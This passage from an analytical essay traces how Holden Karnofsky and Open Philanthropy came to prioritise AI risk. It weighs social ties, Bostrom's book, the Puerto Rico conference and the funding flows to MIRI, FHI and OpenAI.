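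Karnofsky's record is a bigger problem for the theory. Gleiberman traces the movement's origins to GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, and Giving What We Can. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long rejection of the case for funding MIRI, and he later controlled far more money than anyone at Giving What We Can. If the movement's core had already agreed about AI, its largest funder would not have needed to investigate for two years. 80,000 Hours also gave catastrophic risks and global health almost the same score in January 2014. Gleiberman has shown that an influential group cared about existential risk from the start, but not that the movement as a whole had already prioritised it.

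The theory does help to explain a change that the surveys and budgets don't show. Gleiberman notes that the movement's leaders began to endorse work on AI and existential risk more openly around 2016 and 2017. Before then, a young charity that talked about superintelligence risked looking foolish. Once Russell, Gates and the head of Y Combinator had expressed concern, that was less likely, and people who had been worried for years probably found it easier to say so in public. The change took time. The movement's handbook and its two best-known popular books, all published in 2015, were still mostly about poverty.

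### San Francisco and its friendships

GiveWell finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013 (GiveWell 2013). It had five full-time employees and shared an office with Good Ventures. Karnofsky's first doubts about the experts' silence came after this move.

He had been around believers for years without being convinced, which is a reason to doubt that he later just came to agree with the people around him. In New York, he had spent some of his free time with people from MIRI's circle, and he had attended MIRI's 2011 Singularity Summit. His critique of MIRI came out the following year. In San Francisco, he had more contact with people who worked in AI. He could have called them from New York to ask what their colleagues thought, but he was more likely to hear about it over dinner.

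In his account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky called his changing social circle a real but "relatively minor" factor. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at FHI and had much stronger connections to other effective altruists. His other housemates were sympathetic to the movement but not deeply involved, and he saw few other effective altruists socially, though he worked with a fair number. People are bad at noticing how much their friends influence them, so his estimate may be too low.

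Karnofsky's ties to AI researchers later became closer. When Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI that March, it disclosed that he lived with two OpenAI researchers who also advised the foundation, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. It did not disclose when these relationships began, so they could have been a result of his interest in AI as well as a cause of it.

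Friendship also doesn't explain Karnofsky's decisions well. If he had simply absorbed his friends' opinions, he should have absorbed most of them. But he ranked biosecurity ahead of AI for more than a year after his views began to shift, and Open Philanthropy kept strong reservations about MIRI's research even as it gave MIRI money. Moving to San Francisco probably helped him find out sooner that his theory about the experts was wrong. It may also have made him less willing to look for reasons to doubt his new theory.

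### How much of the attention came from outside?

Much of the work behind the book and the conference came from within effective altruism or from its close allies, so they were not entirely outside influences on the movement. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at FHI, where Ord was a colleague, and Tallinn, who paid for the Puerto Rico conference, also gave money to MIRI and FHI. Daniel Dewey of FHI worked on the open letter and the grant competition before he joined the Open Philanthropy Project. Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination" between FHI and effective altruism, in which FHI supplied ideas such as existential risk and the movement influenced how FHI chose its research topics.

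The money then went to MIRI and FHI, where the argument had started. In 2017, Open Philanthropy followed its first grant to MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). That was $1.25 million a year, slightly more than MIRI's entire income in 2014. FHI received £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though a hiring freeze at Oxford left much of the larger grant unspent. FHI's two grants totaled nearly 20 times the roughly £760,000 that Sandberg reports it received from individual donors before 2016.

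The whole sequence forms a loop:

FHI and MIRI developed the argument about AI risk. Bostrom then published it in *Superintelligence*, and FLI gathered researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss it. After outsiders responded, Open Philanthropy was persuaded and went on to fund FHI and MIRI.

The loop was open at the third step, where people outside the movement could have rejected the argument bluntly. If it had been closed, the movement would only have heard its own opinion repeated, which would have been worthless as a check on the argument.

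Russell is the best example of an independent voice. He had given the keynote address at an AI conference that FHI hosted in September 2013, but his interest in the eventual effects of AI went back to the 1990s, before FHI existed, and his reputation did not depend on anyone in the movement. He had also explained his concerns to GiveWell before he received any money from it or FLI. Another example is Eric Horvitz, who had helped lead the AAAI's panel on the long-term future of AI.

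Other outside voices are harder to classify. Hassabis ran his own company but had been in contact with FHI since at least 2011, and Musk, who did not need anyone's money, was not an expert. They added much more publicity than independent checking.

Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy that the attention AI risk had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to effective altruists, and listed this as one of their accomplishments. He took it as a sign of early insight, while admitting that the case was far from settled. But drawing attention to a cause is mainly evidence of skill at doing so, and it shows insight only if the cause is important, which is what he was trying to find out.

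Without *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference, a different book or meeting might have had much the same effect a few years later. Bostrom and the conference's organisers wanted to make AI risk respectable, and they would have kept trying if the book had sold badly. FHI had been holding conferences on AI since 2011, and Russell was already proposing a retreat for AI researchers.

### Whether, when and in whom

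The Open Philanthropy Project's direction was already visible before the book came out. In March 2013, GiveWell guessed that the best giving opportunities lay outside its traditional work, so it was going to examine new causes in any case. By June 2014, Karnofsky hoped to make AI risk a priority, though a strong rebuttal from the researchers he was consulting might still have led him to drop it.

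The events most clearly affected how soon he acted. Suppose that without the book and the conference, the project would have had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of adopting AI risk in each year after 2016. It would have waited 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, on average. The chance that it still had not adopted AI risk by the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have been 0.7⁶, or about 12%. On these figures, the rise was very likely to happen eventually, but the events brought it forward by several years.

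The book and the conference also affected some people much more than others. Ord, Beckstead and Shulman already believed that existential risk mattered, and Berger was not persuaded until much later. The people most likely to change their minds in 2014 and 2015 already knew the argument and were waiting for qualified outsiders to examine it. Karnofsky had known it since 2007. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the foundation's 2016 grant to Russell's centre, credited FLI with partly winning him over, though he gave more weight to the reaction to Bostrom's book. Few effective altruists were in his position, but he could direct more money than the rest of them put together.

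A delay of three or four years would have mattered because some opportunities did not last. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Under the agreement, Karnofsky joined the laboratory's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance. After Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $30 million would probably not have been enough to get a donor onto the board.
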